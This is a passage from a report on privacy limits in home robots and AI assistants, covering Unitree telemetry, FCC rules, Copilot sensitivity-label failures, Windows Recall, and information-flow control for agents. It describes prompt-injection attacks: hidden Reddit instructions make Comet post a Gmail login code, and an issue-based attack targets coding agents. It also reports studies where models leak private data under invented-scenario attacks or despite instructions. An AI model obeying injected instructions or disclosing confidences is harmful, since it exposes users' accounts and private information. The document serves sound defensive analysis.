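The traffic figures are hard to reconcile. Each report was about 4.6 kilobytes, or about 1.3 megabytes a day in total. Yet Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues give a rate of 1.03 megabits per second for the connection to the main server, which would be about 11 gigabytes a day, more than 8,000 times as much. The higher figure might describe a short burst, or the connection might have carried data that the researchers did not decode. The difference matters because one megabit per second is enough for modest video. The detailed capture lasted only 10 minutes, long enough for two or three reports, and a longer one would help to explain the difference.

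Unitree responded on 29 September. Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025) reports the company's statement that its robots work offline by default and connect to the internet only if a user authorises it. Unitree said that connected robots send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's region. It also promised not to collect private or sensitive data without consent, and to improve how it manages permissions.

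The two accounts are partly compatible. Battery and joint readings could count as "health status", and a robot that starts offline can still report every five minutes after someone connects it to Wi-Fi to use another feature. The accounts disagree more clearly about where the data goes. Mayoral-Vilches's longer report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), places the servers within China's network infrastructure. Network addresses don't always indicate where a server is physically located, so this alone doesn't show that Unitree's statement is false.

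They also disagree about consent. The researchers argue that the reporting breaks the GDPR's rules on having a legal basis for processing data and telling people about it, though this is their opinion and not a regulator's finding. Alias Robotics also sells robot security, and the brief recommends the kind of AI defence that the company develops. The intercepted reports are still good evidence that the G1 sent data without notice, but the evidence that it sent sound or images is weak.

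Makris and Finisterre had separately found a flaw that let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control of several Unitree models. An attacker with that control could presumably collect sound and images regardless of what Unitree's own software sends. Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes. Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and connect the robots only to an isolated Wi-Fi network. Isolation also helps protect the robot's internal streams. The robot did not encrypt them, so another device on the same network could listen in.

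### Restricting robots by where they are made

Most customers can't analyse a robot's traffic as Alias did, but a government can restrict which robots reach the market. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did this on 28 July 2026. Its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026) also adds "advanced robotic devices" to the Covered List, which names equipment that the government considers an unacceptable risk to national security or to the safety of Americans. The listing covers robots made in any foreign country, not only China.

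The notice quotes a finding by national security agencies that these robots "collect data that could be leveraged by malign actors to surveil Americans". The agencies also cite US dependence on foreign suppliers and the risk that someone could take over a robot remotely. The FCC had little discretion, since the law requires it to add equipment to the list after such a finding.

Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before a company can import or sell them, and new models on the list can't get it. This is narrower than a ban on foreign robots. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), shops may keep selling models the agency has already authorised, owners may keep using robots they have bought, and the federal government's own purchases are unaffected. The Department of War can also exempt a model or a whole class of robots that it finds safe.

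Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* (2026) reports that the definition of advanced robotic devices covers mobile machines such as humanoids, four-legged robots and autonomous mobile robots. Engadget treats DJI's vacuums as covered, and suggests that DJI may use Local Data Mode in arguing for an exemption. DJI gave prices only for Europe when it launched the Romo 2.

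Restricting robots by origin is easy to enforce and protects buyers who know nothing about network traffic, but origin is a poor guide to what a robot sends. A foreign vacuum needs an exemption even if it keeps all its images at home, while an American robot can upload everything without one. Robots already in use also remain connected. They are allowed to receive software updates at least until 1 January 2029, according to the FCC notice quoted in Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. If the FCC doesn't extend that date, the restriction could eventually leave American owners with robots that nobody is allowed to update against new attacks.

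### When the vendor withdraws a limit

A customer may choose a device because it keeps recordings at home, then lose that option through an update. In March 2025, Amazon told some owners of its Echo smart speakers and displays that it would remove the "Do Not Send Voice Recordings" setting. The change took effect on 28 March, Ars Technica reported.

Only three Echo models had offered the setting, and only to customers in the United States who used them in English. With it on, the device converted a spoken request into text and sent Amazon only the text. Amazon still learned what people had asked for, but not how they sounded or who was talking in the background. The company explained that it was expanding Alexa with generative AI features that relied on processing in its cloud.

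Amazon moved the affected customers to another setting, "Don't save recordings". The device now sends the sound to Amazon, which deletes it after processing the request. The two settings have similar names, but the old one limited transmission and the new one limits storage. A customer could in principle check the old setting by studying the device's network traffic, as researchers did with the G1, but nobody outside Amazon can easily check whether the company has deleted a recording.

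Amazon had a plausible technical reason for removing the setting, since large language models need more computing power than a small speaker has. But the devices could already turn speech into text themselves, and a cloud model can work with text. The model might miss tone of voice or make more mistakes with names. Amazon could have kept the setting for customers willing to accept these drawbacks, though it would have had to maintain an option that perhaps few people used.

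Customers who disliked the change could mute the microphone or stop using the device. An organisation has more bargaining power and can write a limit into its purchase contract, with a right to return the devices if the vendor removes the limit. For households, a limit lasts longer if it doesn't depend on the vendor, such as blocking a vacuum on the home router, which an update to the vacuum can't undo.

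### Recordings that people watch

Like Tau, other companies have human reviewers label recordings for training. Customers who know that AI processes their recordings may not realise that people see them too.

MIT Technology Review reported in December 2022 on 15 pictures taken by test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum, including a series showing a woman sitting on a toilet. iRobot had sent the footage to Scale AI, which hires contract workers to label data, and workers in Venezuela had posted the pictures in private online groups in 2020.

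iRobot said that the pictures came from modified development robots, which it never sold, and that the people who used them had signed agreements and knew the robots were recording. Ordinary customers therefore had no reason to think that their own vacuums had sent such pictures. When MIT Technology Review later spoke to some of the testers, they said the company had misled them about who would see the footage. The workers had also broken confidentiality rules by sharing it. A contract gave iRobot grounds to end its business with the supplier, as it said it would, but could not take the pictures back.

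The same practice has since spread to smart glasses in ordinary use. In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported on workers in Nairobi who labelled footage from Meta's glasses for the contractor Sama. The workers said they had seen bank cards and people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. Meta said it sometimes uses contractors to review what people share with its AI assistant, and first filters the data to protect privacy. The workers said the face-blurring software sometimes failed.

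These accounts come mostly from workers the newspapers did not name, so they can't show how common such footage was. But even a face filter that rarely fails will almost certainly miss some faces over many frames. Blurring a face also does little to protect someone filmed naked in their own bathroom by a partner's or flatmate's glasses.

The iRobot testers had at least agreed to take part in a data-collection project. People who wear smart glasses may think of their questions to the assistant as private searches, and bystanders have not agreed to anything. A company can reduce the harm by keeping human review off until the user separately consents to it, and by discarding footage from bathrooms and bedrooms before anyone labels it. It can also pay people to stage ordinary scenes, but staged footage is more expensive and less varied, which partly explains why companies want real footage.

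### Retention periods and leftover copies

A retention period is the time a company keeps data before deleting it. It limits how much data an intruder or a curious employee could see, or a court could demand, at any one time. Suppose a robot records a one-hour cleaning every week. With a 30-day period, the company holds at most 5 hours of video from that home. If it keeps everything, it holds 156 hours after three years.

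Short retention periods have drawbacks for customers as well as companies. A fault that appears only every few months is hard to diagnose if the logs are deleted after one month. Boston Dynamics' six-month period for service logs is a reasonable compromise, but it applies only if the company no longer needs the logs, which leaves the decision to the company. Matic's policy is looser still. It ties retention to the purpose of the data, and once that purpose ends, the company may delete the data, anonymise it or merely isolate it from further processing.

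Deleting a recording in an app may remove only the copy that the customer can see. *Deebot Robot Vacuums Are Using Photos and Audio to Train Their AI* (Schneier, 2024) notes that the privacy policy of Ecovacs, a Chinese vacuum maker, allowed the company to keep and use voice recordings, photos and videos that customers had deleted through its app. Other copies may remain in backups, in a labelling contractor's files or on the phone of a support worker who saved a screenshot.

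Data derived from a recording is easy to overlook because it no longer looks like a recording. A transcript contains everything a person said, and a map made from deleted video still shows where the bedroom is. To delete a recording completely, a company needs to track everything it has made from the recording. The simplest method is to give each recording an identifier and attach it to every transcript, label and map made from that recording, so that the company can find them all with one request.

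In May 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely by default. When parents asked for deletion, the FTC said, Amazon deleted the audio but kept written transcripts. Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million and change its deletion practices. The settlement also barred Amazon from training its algorithms on children's data that was subject to deletion.

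China may soon make data deletion a design requirement for humanoid robots. On 2 December 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced plans for a mandatory standard. Companies would have to clear data within set time limits and irreversibly destroy all data on a robot when it is scrapped, according to *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) lists the same two duties, along with informed consent, encrypted storage of biometric data and automatic safeguards in private settings.

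From 3 to 9 December, the ministry asked for comments on a plan to write a standard, although people sometimes call the plan a draft standard. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that the drafting is to take 18 months, so the text would be ready around the middle of 2028. It also reports that the standard would require deletion at a user's request, and that Unitree and other manufacturers are helping to write it. The manufacturers know best what a robot stores and where, but also have an interest in generous time limits.

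Destroying data when a robot is scrapped is useful because a second-hand or discarded robot may still hold a map of its former owner's home. This works best if the robot encrypts its storage, because destroying the key makes all the data unreadable at once. It doesn't affect copies the robot has already uploaded. The time limits matter much more for those copies, but the published summaries don't give any figures.

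### What deletion leaves in a trained model

A later deletion can't undo training because of how a model learns. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are often billions of numbers. During training, software compares the model's output for an example with the desired output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. In its simplest form, one step is

*w*′ = *w* − η*g*(*w*, *x*),

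where *w* stands for the weights before the step, *w*′ for the weights after it, *x* for the recording, *g* for the direction in which the error grows fastest and η for the size of the step. Deleting *x* from the archive leaves *w*′ as it is.

A company can remove one customer's data exactly from some calculations. If it has published the average *m* of 1,000 customers' room sizes and a customer with a room of size *x* withdraws, the new average is (1000*m* − *x*)/999. Neural networks have no such shortcut because each training step starts from the weights that the previous steps produced, so leaving out one recording would have changed every later step. The only general way to get exactly the model that would have existed without the recording is to retrain from a point before it was used.

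In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to delete a recording from a trained system with less retraining. The company splits its data into separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their answers. With 20 equal parts, deleting one recording means retraining one model on 5% of the data. The method helps less when requests come in batches, since thirty deletions spread at random would affect about 16 of the 20 models. Keeping each household's footage in one part reduces this problem, because a household's request then affects only one model. However, each model learns from less data, so the combination may perform worse than a single large model.

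How much the remaining effect matters depends on the model. One kitchen among thousands will usually change a cleaning robot's movements very little, and nobody could reconstruct the kitchen from how the robot wipes a counter. Models that generate pictures are riskier. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) that image generators can reproduce some of their training pictures almost exactly, including photographs of individual people. This happened mostly with pictures that appeared many times in the training data. A household robot model that plans by generating video, such as 1X's newer one, might be open to a similar attack, especially if it was trained on weekly recordings of the same living room.

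A regulator can also order a company to delete models trained on misused recordings. In 2023 the FTC accused Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, of letting employees and contractors watch customers' private videos and of using videos to train algorithms without consent. The settlement required Ring to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. Deletion removes the benefit of the misuse, but it depends on a regulator finding out and bringing a case, which a single customer can't count on.

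Keeping a recording out of training is far easier than removing its effect later. A company could wait 30 days before training on a robot's new footage, to give customers time to review and withdraw it. The delay would do the company little harm, since footage of a kitchen is just as useful a month later.

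## Keeping AI assistants out of files and screens

An AI assistant for office work usually gets information from search indexes, connected accounts and screen captures rather than a camera. A search index is a catalogue of text from files and messages that lets the assistant find passages quickly. The user connects an account, such as a mailbox, by giving the assistant a token, a digital key that sets out what the assistant may do there. A screen capture is a picture of whatever the user has open.

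Limits on these channels are often coarse. An access token that allows reading but not sending e-mail usually lets the assistant read the whole mailbox, including any messages from the user's doctor.

### How a question reaches the model

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's documents, e-mails and chats. According to Microsoft, if an employee asks about plans for the Leeds office, Copilot searches the organisation's data through Microsoft Graph and adds relevant material to the question. It sends this longer prompt to a language model, uses Graph again to process the reply, and returns an answer. TechTarget's *Understand Microsoft Copilot security concerns* points out that the employee doesn't see the longer prompt.

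Part of the search uses a semantic index, which turns each passage into a vector, or list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. A common measure of closeness between vectors *a* and *b* is *a*·*b*/(|*a*||*b*|), which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. A question about closing the Leeds office can therefore bring up a memo about "consolidating northern sites", even if the memo never uses the words "closing" or "Leeds".

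Operators can restrict access at several points along this path. One restriction relies on a sensitivity label, a mark such as "confidential" that software is meant to follow.

| Stage | What Copilot does | Restriction at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Receives the typed text | A scan for data such as card numbers, which can block the question or keep it out of web searches |
| Retrieval | Searches for matching items | The employee's permissions and the exclusion of whole sites |
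| Label check | Compares each item's label with the organisation's rules | A rule that withholds the content of items with certain labels |
| Model input | Combines the question with the remaining text | Instructions to the model |
| Answer | Returns text and citations, and stores a copy | Retention settings and labels on new files |

By the last two stages the model already has the text, so a restriction there can only affect what it does with it.

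The scan of the question looks for recognisable types of data, so it misses many business secrets. In an example from Microsoft's 2024 documentation, an employee mentions a possible takeover of a company called Fabrikam, and Copilot sends Bing the queries "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". Microsoft removes the user's and the organisation's identifiers from such queries. These queries don't mention the takeover, but they do name the target. To keep that name from being sent to Bing, the organisation would have to define it as sensitive or turn web search off.

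### When an assistant inherits a user's access

Copilot searches with the permissions of the person who asks. This keeps it out of a colleague's private mailbox, but most employees can open far more than they realize. If a personnel manager saves a salary spreadsheet on a site that the whole company can read, it may go unnoticed for years, until an employee asks Copilot how their pay compares with the team's and Copilot finds it.

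Copilot hasn't broken any permission in this case, because the permission was too broad from the start. The file stayed private only because nobody knew where to look. Semantic search removes much of that protection, since the employee can find the file without knowing its name or guessing a word in it.

The way someone shares a file also affects which index it enters. According to Microsoft's documentation, a link open to the whole company does not add a file to the organisation-wide index, and the file enters a person's own index only after they select the link. New files on a site that at least two people can access enter the organisation-wide index daily, without anyone having to select a link.

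Correcting the permissions is the most thorough remedy and also keeps out colleagues who shouldn't see the files, but a large organisation may have years of files to check. An administrator can more quickly exclude a sensitive site from the index, but this also removes it from ordinary search, so a payroll team, for example, can no longer search its own files. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Use Data Loss Prevention to Stop Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat* (2025) recommends another setting, Restricted Content Discovery, for keeping Copilot away from several sites at once.

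An assistant with access to a user's mailbox can read messages from strangers, any of which could contain a prompt injection. Asböck (2026) reports in *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* that since August 2026 administrators have been able to stop Copilot from using external or untrusted e-mail. The setting is in preview and off by default. It would suit a research department better than a sales team, whose work consists largely of external e-mail.

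### What the label check misses

A label does not necessarily stop Copilot from reading a file. The organisation also needs a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that specifies which labels Copilot must follow. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, warns administrators to check for such a rule before promising their lawyers that Copilot cannot read a library.

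Some labels also encrypt the file. Microsoft says Copilot then checks whether the user has the rights to view the file and to extract text from it. An organisation can therefore let people read a contract but keep its text from Copilot by withholding the right to extract text, which also prevents those people from copying passages.

Microsoft's documentation of the DLP rule lists several gaps:

- It covers only e-mails sent on or after 1 January 2025.
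- It doesn't cover calendar invitations, or files stored outside SharePoint Online and OneDrive.
- It can't scan a file that an employee uploads directly into a prompt.
- A change to a rule can take up to four hours to have an effect.

The upload gap is probably the easiest to exploit, even by accident. If Copilot won't summarise a report, an employee may attach a copy.

Copilot can also reveal that a restricted item exists. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test with a confidential e-mail about a fictitious "Project Bunny". Copilot answered that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content. That answer helps employees who are allowed to read the e-mail, because they now know to look for it. But citing a file called "Leeds redundancies" would reveal the secret even if Copilot withheld the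 content.

The rule has no effect on sensitive files that nobody has labelled. Microsoft plans a control that would keep unlabelled files and e-mails out of answers from Cowork, its agent for longer office tasks, if software has already classified them as sensitive. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated date. Since July 2026, files that Copilot creates have carried the highest label found in their sources, but this doesn't keep the source text from the model (Kusenberg, *Copilot Created the Document*, 2026).

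### The Copilot fault of early 2026

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised e-mails labelled confidential in Outlook's Sent Items and Drafts folders, even where an organisation had correctly configured a rule against it. In its advisory, CW1226324, Microsoft blamed a "code issue". The inbox seems to have been unaffected, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*. However, sent replies often quote the message they answer, so Copilot may have read incoming mail that way.

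Office 365 for IT Pros reports that customers first reported the problem on 21 January. The Stack's *28 days later copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* says that date could mark either the first complaint or an update that broke the check, because Microsoft added the date to the record later.

Microsoft issued the advisory on 3 February and began deploying a fix within three hours of logging the fault. In the first alert, it said only that Copilot was "improperly summarizing email messages", which may be why few people noticed it. Microsoft was still rolling out the fix on 10 February. BleepingComputer drew wider attention to the fault on 18 February, when Microsoft was contacting some of the affected users. A day later the fix had not reached every customer, and Microsoft expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February. The fault may therefore have lasted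 four weeks or more for some organisations.

According to TechInformed, Microsoft did not disclose when the fault first appeared, how many organisations it affected or how many e-mails Copilot processed. A notice about the fault appeared on an IT support dashboard of NHS England, part of Britain's public health service. Shrivastava (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users*, cites the BBC's report that only their authors could still access the e-mails and that the fault had not exposed patient data.

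Microsoft replied that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". It said its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", although Copilot's behaviour did not match the intended design.

The employees were allowed to read their own e-mails. Freestone (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*, calls this technically true but beside the point, because the rule existed to stop the AI from processing the e-mails. A law firm, for example, might promise a client that no AI system will process the client's documents. If Copilot summarises a draft letter to that client, the firm has broken its promise even if only the lawyer who wrote the letter sees the summary.

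A summary can also reach more people than the e-mail. A manager might ask Copilot for an overview of a project and paste the answer into a memo, unaware that part of it came from a confidential draft. Microsoft also stores prompts and answers, as CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* points out, so a summary could remain after the author has deleted the draft. The data protection policies remained intact in the system, but Copilot did not apply them in those two folders.

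The practical harm may still have been small. Microsoft says it doesn't train its underlying models on this data, and none of these accounts includes a case of confidential content reaching an outsider. Microsoft did not answer The Stack's questions about whether this had happened.

More broadly, Freestone objects that the labels, the rules and the AI all belong to one platform, so customers had no independent way to notice the failure. He recommends a separate layer of control, though he is chief strategy officer of Kiteworks, which sells one. Such a layer could have caught this fault, but it would cost money and have its own bugs. A cheaper precaution is to keep a labelled dummy message in each folder and regularly ask Copilot about it. Office 365 for IT Pros similarly notes that Sent Items is an obvious folder for Microsoft to check in its own testing.

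### Hiding windows from Windows Recall

Label checks can't protect text from software that photographs the screen. Windows Recall, a feature of some newer PCs, saves a picture of the screen every few seconds so the user can search for something they saw earlier. Microsoft delayed it in 2024 after security researchers criticised its design, and released it generally in April 2025. It is off until the user turns it on. Recall encrypts the pictures and keeps them on the computer, so the main risk is that someone else gains access to that computer.

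Users can list apps and websites for Recall to leave out, and Recall also skips private windows in major browsers. The list covers only what the user thought of in advance. Recall may also still capture parts of an excluded website that appear in the browser's history or are embedded in another page.

A separate filter is meant to discard pictures that contain passwords, card numbers or national identity numbers. Like the masks that hide objects in a robot's video, it has to recognise what it should hide. Avram Piltch tested a preview version for Tom's Hardware in December 2024. The filter worked on the payment pages of two online shops, but Recall saved a card number and a password typed into Notepad, a social security number in a loan form, and a card number on a web page Piltch had made. The Register tested the released version in August 2025 and found that it still saved some card numbers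 and passwords. Both tests used only a handful of examples, so they don't establish how often the filter fails, and Microsoft may have improved it since.

An app can protect itself without relying on the list or the filter. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began marking its window on Windows 11 with a flag that video services use to prevent copying. Windows then leaves the window blank in any screen capture. Signal warned that this could interfere with screen readers, which some blind people need, and let users turn the flag off. Two months later the browser Brave began reporting every tab to Windows as private, which keeps the tab out of Recall but still allows ordinary screenshots.

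These measures cover only one computer. Someone who excludes their e-mail program from Recall has no control over what the recipient's computer saves.

### Site settings in browser agents

A browser agent reads web pages and clicks on them for the user. Much like Copilot, it can often see whatever the logged-in user can see. When OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025, a control in the address bar let users hide a site from ChatGPT. Users could also run the agent logged out, which kept it away from their accounts. Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, which began as a pilot in August 2025, let users grant access site by site and blocked some categories of site, such as financial services.

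Site settings are easy to understand, but they are coarse. A user who wants help with one e-mail has to give the agent access to the whole webmail site. Blocking a bank's website also does little to keep the user's statements from the agent if the bank sends them by e-mail.

Researchers at Brave showed in August 2025 why it is risky to give an AI assistant access to several sites. They hid instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Perplexity's browser, Comet, to summarise the page. Comet followed the instructions, found the user's e-mail address, opened their Gmail, read a one-time login code and posted both the address and the code in a reply on Reddit. Brave makes a competing browser, but it published the steps of the attack. A setting that kept Comet out of Gmail during the summary would have protected the code, even if Comet still followed the attacker's instructions.

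Before the pilot, Anthropic ran tests that included 123 attacks. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. The safeguards included more than site permissions, so the figures don't show how much of the reduction came from the permissions.

### Withholding data or asking a model to be discreet

An operator can withhold data from a model, or provide the data and instruct the model not to reveal it. The second option is more flexible because the model can decide what to share as a conversation develops, but an attacker can try to influence that decision.

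*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) compares the two options for an agent that speaks to outsiders on a user's behalf, for example to book a restaurant table. The restaurant needs a name and a telephone number, and perhaps allergies, but not the user's social security number. This distinction follows Nissenbaum's idea that privacy depends on the setting in which information is shared.

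The ordinary agent in the study had all the user's data and judged each question an outsider asked. The researchers attacked it with questions that invented a new setting. In one, aliens had invaded, and the agent had to reveal the user's age to save the Earth. It is hard to train an agent to resist such attacks, because a useful agent has to share the same information in some settings. For example, it may need to give a doctor medical details that it shouldn't give a restaurant.

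AirGapAgent splits the work between two models. Let *U* be all the user's data, *t* the task and *q* the outsider's question. The first model, the minimiser, selects the data that the task requires:

*U*′ = *M*(*t*, *U*).

The second model exchanges messages with the outsider and receives only *q*, *t* and *U*′. Because *q* never reaches the minimiser, even a completely successful attack can extract only *U*′. If a genuine request needs more, the agent asks the user. Despite its name, the design has no physical air gap, because both models can run on the same networked computer.

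The researchers tested the design with 20 invented people, each described by 26 facts, and 8 tasks. The table shows results for an easier subset of 20 facts and 6 tasks. "Useful data shared" is the percentage of appropriate questions that the agent answered correctly. The last two columns show how often it protected private data.

| Model | Design | Useful data shared | Private data protected | Protected under attack |
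|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Ordinary | 98.9 | 94.4 | 45.2 |
| Gemini Ultra | AirGapAgent | 88.7 | 97.2 | 96.7 |
| Gemini Pro | Ordinary | 74.1 | 95.7 | 37.6 |
| Gemini Pro | AirGapAgent | 65.5 | 97.6 | 92.0 |
| GPT-4 | Ordinary | 79.6 | 93.8 | 31.4 |
| GPT-4 | AirGapAgent | 78.9 | 97.0 | 86.8 |
| Mistral Large | Ordinary | 87.1 | 88.9 | 34.8 |
| Mistral Large | AirGapAgent | 83.2 | 95.7 | 90.9 |

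Without an attack, the two designs protected private data almost equally well, so a test that included no attacks would have missed most of the difference between them. With Gemini Ultra, the stronger protection lowered the share of useful answers by about 10 percentage points.

When the agent answered in its own words instead of choosing from a list, AirGapAgent's protection under attack fell from 93% to 84% on the full set of facts and tasks. Some of this drop may come from the scoring. The minimiser had removed pet ownership every time it was private, yet the agent scored only 30% on it. The second model can't have revealed a fact it never received, but it may have invented an answer or worded its refusal in a way the scoring didn't recognise.

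The minimiser needs a precise description of the task to work well. The agent protected 99.7% of private data from ordinary questions when the minimiser was told that the user was booking a flu vaccination, but 56.7% when it was told only that the subject was health. Someone who tells an agent to "sort out my health stuff" would get much less protection than the table suggests.

The design also assumes that the user's data is trustworthy. This is reasonable for a short list of facts but not for a real mailbox, where a stranger's e-mail could contain instructions for the minimiser. The labels for what was appropriate to share are another weakness. Gemini Ultra generated them and the researchers checked them by hand. Some remained odd, such as those that allowed the agent to tell a job interviewer about holiday preferences.

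### Whether newer models keep confidences

The models in that experiment are now old, but newer ones still misjudged what to share in tests from 2025. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) gave models more than 100 personal details about each invented user, as an assistant with a long memory might have. Each detail was necessary for some tasks and inappropriate for others. Some leading models wrongly revealed up to 69% of the details.

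GPT-5 did much better on a single task, with a violation rate of 0.1%. The rate rose to 9.6% over 40 tasks, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times, because the model revealed different details on different runs. Trying an assistant once and seeing no leak therefore tells a user little about what it will reveal over a year of daily use. Telling models to protect privacy didn't solve the problem, because they tended to share either everything or nothing.

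*MAGPIE* (Juneja and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test, in which several agents had to negotiate while each held private information relevant to the outcome. Even when explicitly told to keep it private, GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of the sensitive information and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%. A negotiator may have good reasons to disclose something, so these rates probably overstate the risk in simpler tasks such as booking a table.

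*Leaky Thoughts* (Green and colleagues, 2025) found that models which reasoned for longer became more careful in their final answers but repeated more private data in their reasoning. That is a problem if a provider logs the reasoning or an attacker gets the model to print it.

Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, used about 700 invented examples to train models to consider what information each setting allows them to share. The training reduced inappropriate disclosures, including on a separate test, and the models still completed their tasks. Such models are therefore better suited to judging borderline requests, such as whether a restaurant needs to know about an allergy. It is still safer to keep a social security number out of the model's input when the task never requires it.

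## Tracking confidential data through an AI agent

An agent can pass every access check and still send confidential information to the wrong person. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to handle the unanswered e-mails in an inbox. One is from Priya and includes a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't allowed to see them yet. An agent with Alex's permissions can read both e-mails and write to both people, so access checks wouldn't stop it from sending Priya's figures to Marco.

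Withholding Priya's e-mail from the model would prevent the leak, but then the agent couldn't answer her. Information-flow control lets the agent read both e-mails but limits where their contents can go. It attaches labels to data, copies them to anything computed from that data, and checks them before any data leaves the system.

### How labels combine

The method is much older than AI agents. In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), the computer scientist Dorothy Denning arranged security labels in a lattice, where some labels are more restrictive than others. Any two labels *a* and *b* have a join, written *a* ⊔ *b*, which is the least restrictive label at least as restrictive as both. Anything computed from data labelled *a* and data labelled *b* gets the label *a* ⊔ *b*.

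In the simplest lattice, data is either public or confidential, and combining the two gives confidential data. A finer lattice uses lists of the people who may read the data. The join is then the intersection of the lists, because only someone who may read both sources should read a mixture of them. Once Alex's agent has read both e-mails, anything it writes has the label

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

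Marco isn't on this list, so the agent can't send him the reply automatically. If Priya had copied Marco on her e-mail, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

The rule applies even if the reply only confirms a lunch date, because software can't easily tell which parts of its input a language model has used. The rule also stops the agent from replying to Priya, who isn't allowed to read Marco's e-mail. Answering each e-mail in a separate session would avoid both problems, but then the agent couldn't use one e-mail to help answer the other.

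Labels can also describe integrity, meaning how far the system should trust the data. This matters for prompt injection, since a stranger's e-mail may contain instructions for the agent. Combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. In a finer version, an integrity label lists everyone who could have written part of the data, and the label for combined data includes everyone on the original lists.

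### From labels to decisions

An agent with information-flow control repeats four steps:

1. Software labels each piece of data that enters the agent, such as the user's request, an e-mail or a search result.
2. It combines the labels of everything the model has read into one label for the model's context, which is the text the model is currently working from. The model's output gets this label too.
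3. Before each tool call, it compares the labels with the policy for that tool.
4. It allows the call, blocks it or asks a person. If the call goes ahead, the result gets a label that reflects both the call and the data the tool read.

Microsoft applies these steps to an attack on coding agents that researchers had already demonstrated. The attacker opens an issue, a kind of public bug report, that asks for information from a company's private code. An employee's agent handles the issue and also has access to the private code.

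| What the agent does | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Receives the employee's request | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
| Reads the attacker's issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public |
| Reads the private code | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private |
| Tries to post a public comment | None | The policy blocks the comment |

Even if the attack fools the model completely, the comment doesn't go out, because the software that checks labels never follows the instructions in the issue. An agent that works only on public code or only on private code can finish without interruption.

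*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) defines two basic policies. The integrity policy allows a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if no untrusted data has influenced it. The reader policy allows the agent to send data only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers. With the reader policy alone, an attacker could still make the agent send nonsense to Alex's colleagues, but could not obtain the sales figures. The integrity policy alone prevents an attacker from triggering a transfer or a message, but the model could still send the figures to Marco by mistake.

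### Why labels accumulate

Under these rules, a context's label can become more restrictive but never less. If one document in ten is confidential, an agent that reads 20 documents at random has an 88% chance of reading at least one confidential document (1 − 0.9²⁰). Once it has, the system treats everything the agent writes as confidential. Lists of readers shrink even faster, as Alex's did after two e-mails.

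Conventional software has the same problem, but an engineer can often trace which variables affect a result. In a language model, any word of the input may influence any word of the output. *Information Flow Control* (2026), a project summary from DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, describes the result as a "taint explosion" in which coarse labels spread to nearly everything.

Dividing the work among several agents can help, because each agent then has its own context. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated this without language models. They generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each, marked some calls as sensitive and measured how many calls ended up labeled sensitive.

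Passing messages through other agents led to more restricted calls, because each agent that relays sensitive data picks up its label. With five working agents and 4 sensitive calls out of 20, routing everything through a central coordinator raised the share of restricted calls by about 5 percentage points compared with direct connections, and connecting the agents in a ring raised it by about 3. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the share in every arrangement.

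Using more agents also helped but created more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 have 190. Even the ideal arrangement left many calls restricted, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need declassification, the deliberate, authorised release of data to people whom its label would otherwise exclude. The simulation assumed that an agent's label never resets and that its tasks resemble random networks of tool calls, so the percentages may not apply to a real office.

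### Hiding data from the planning model

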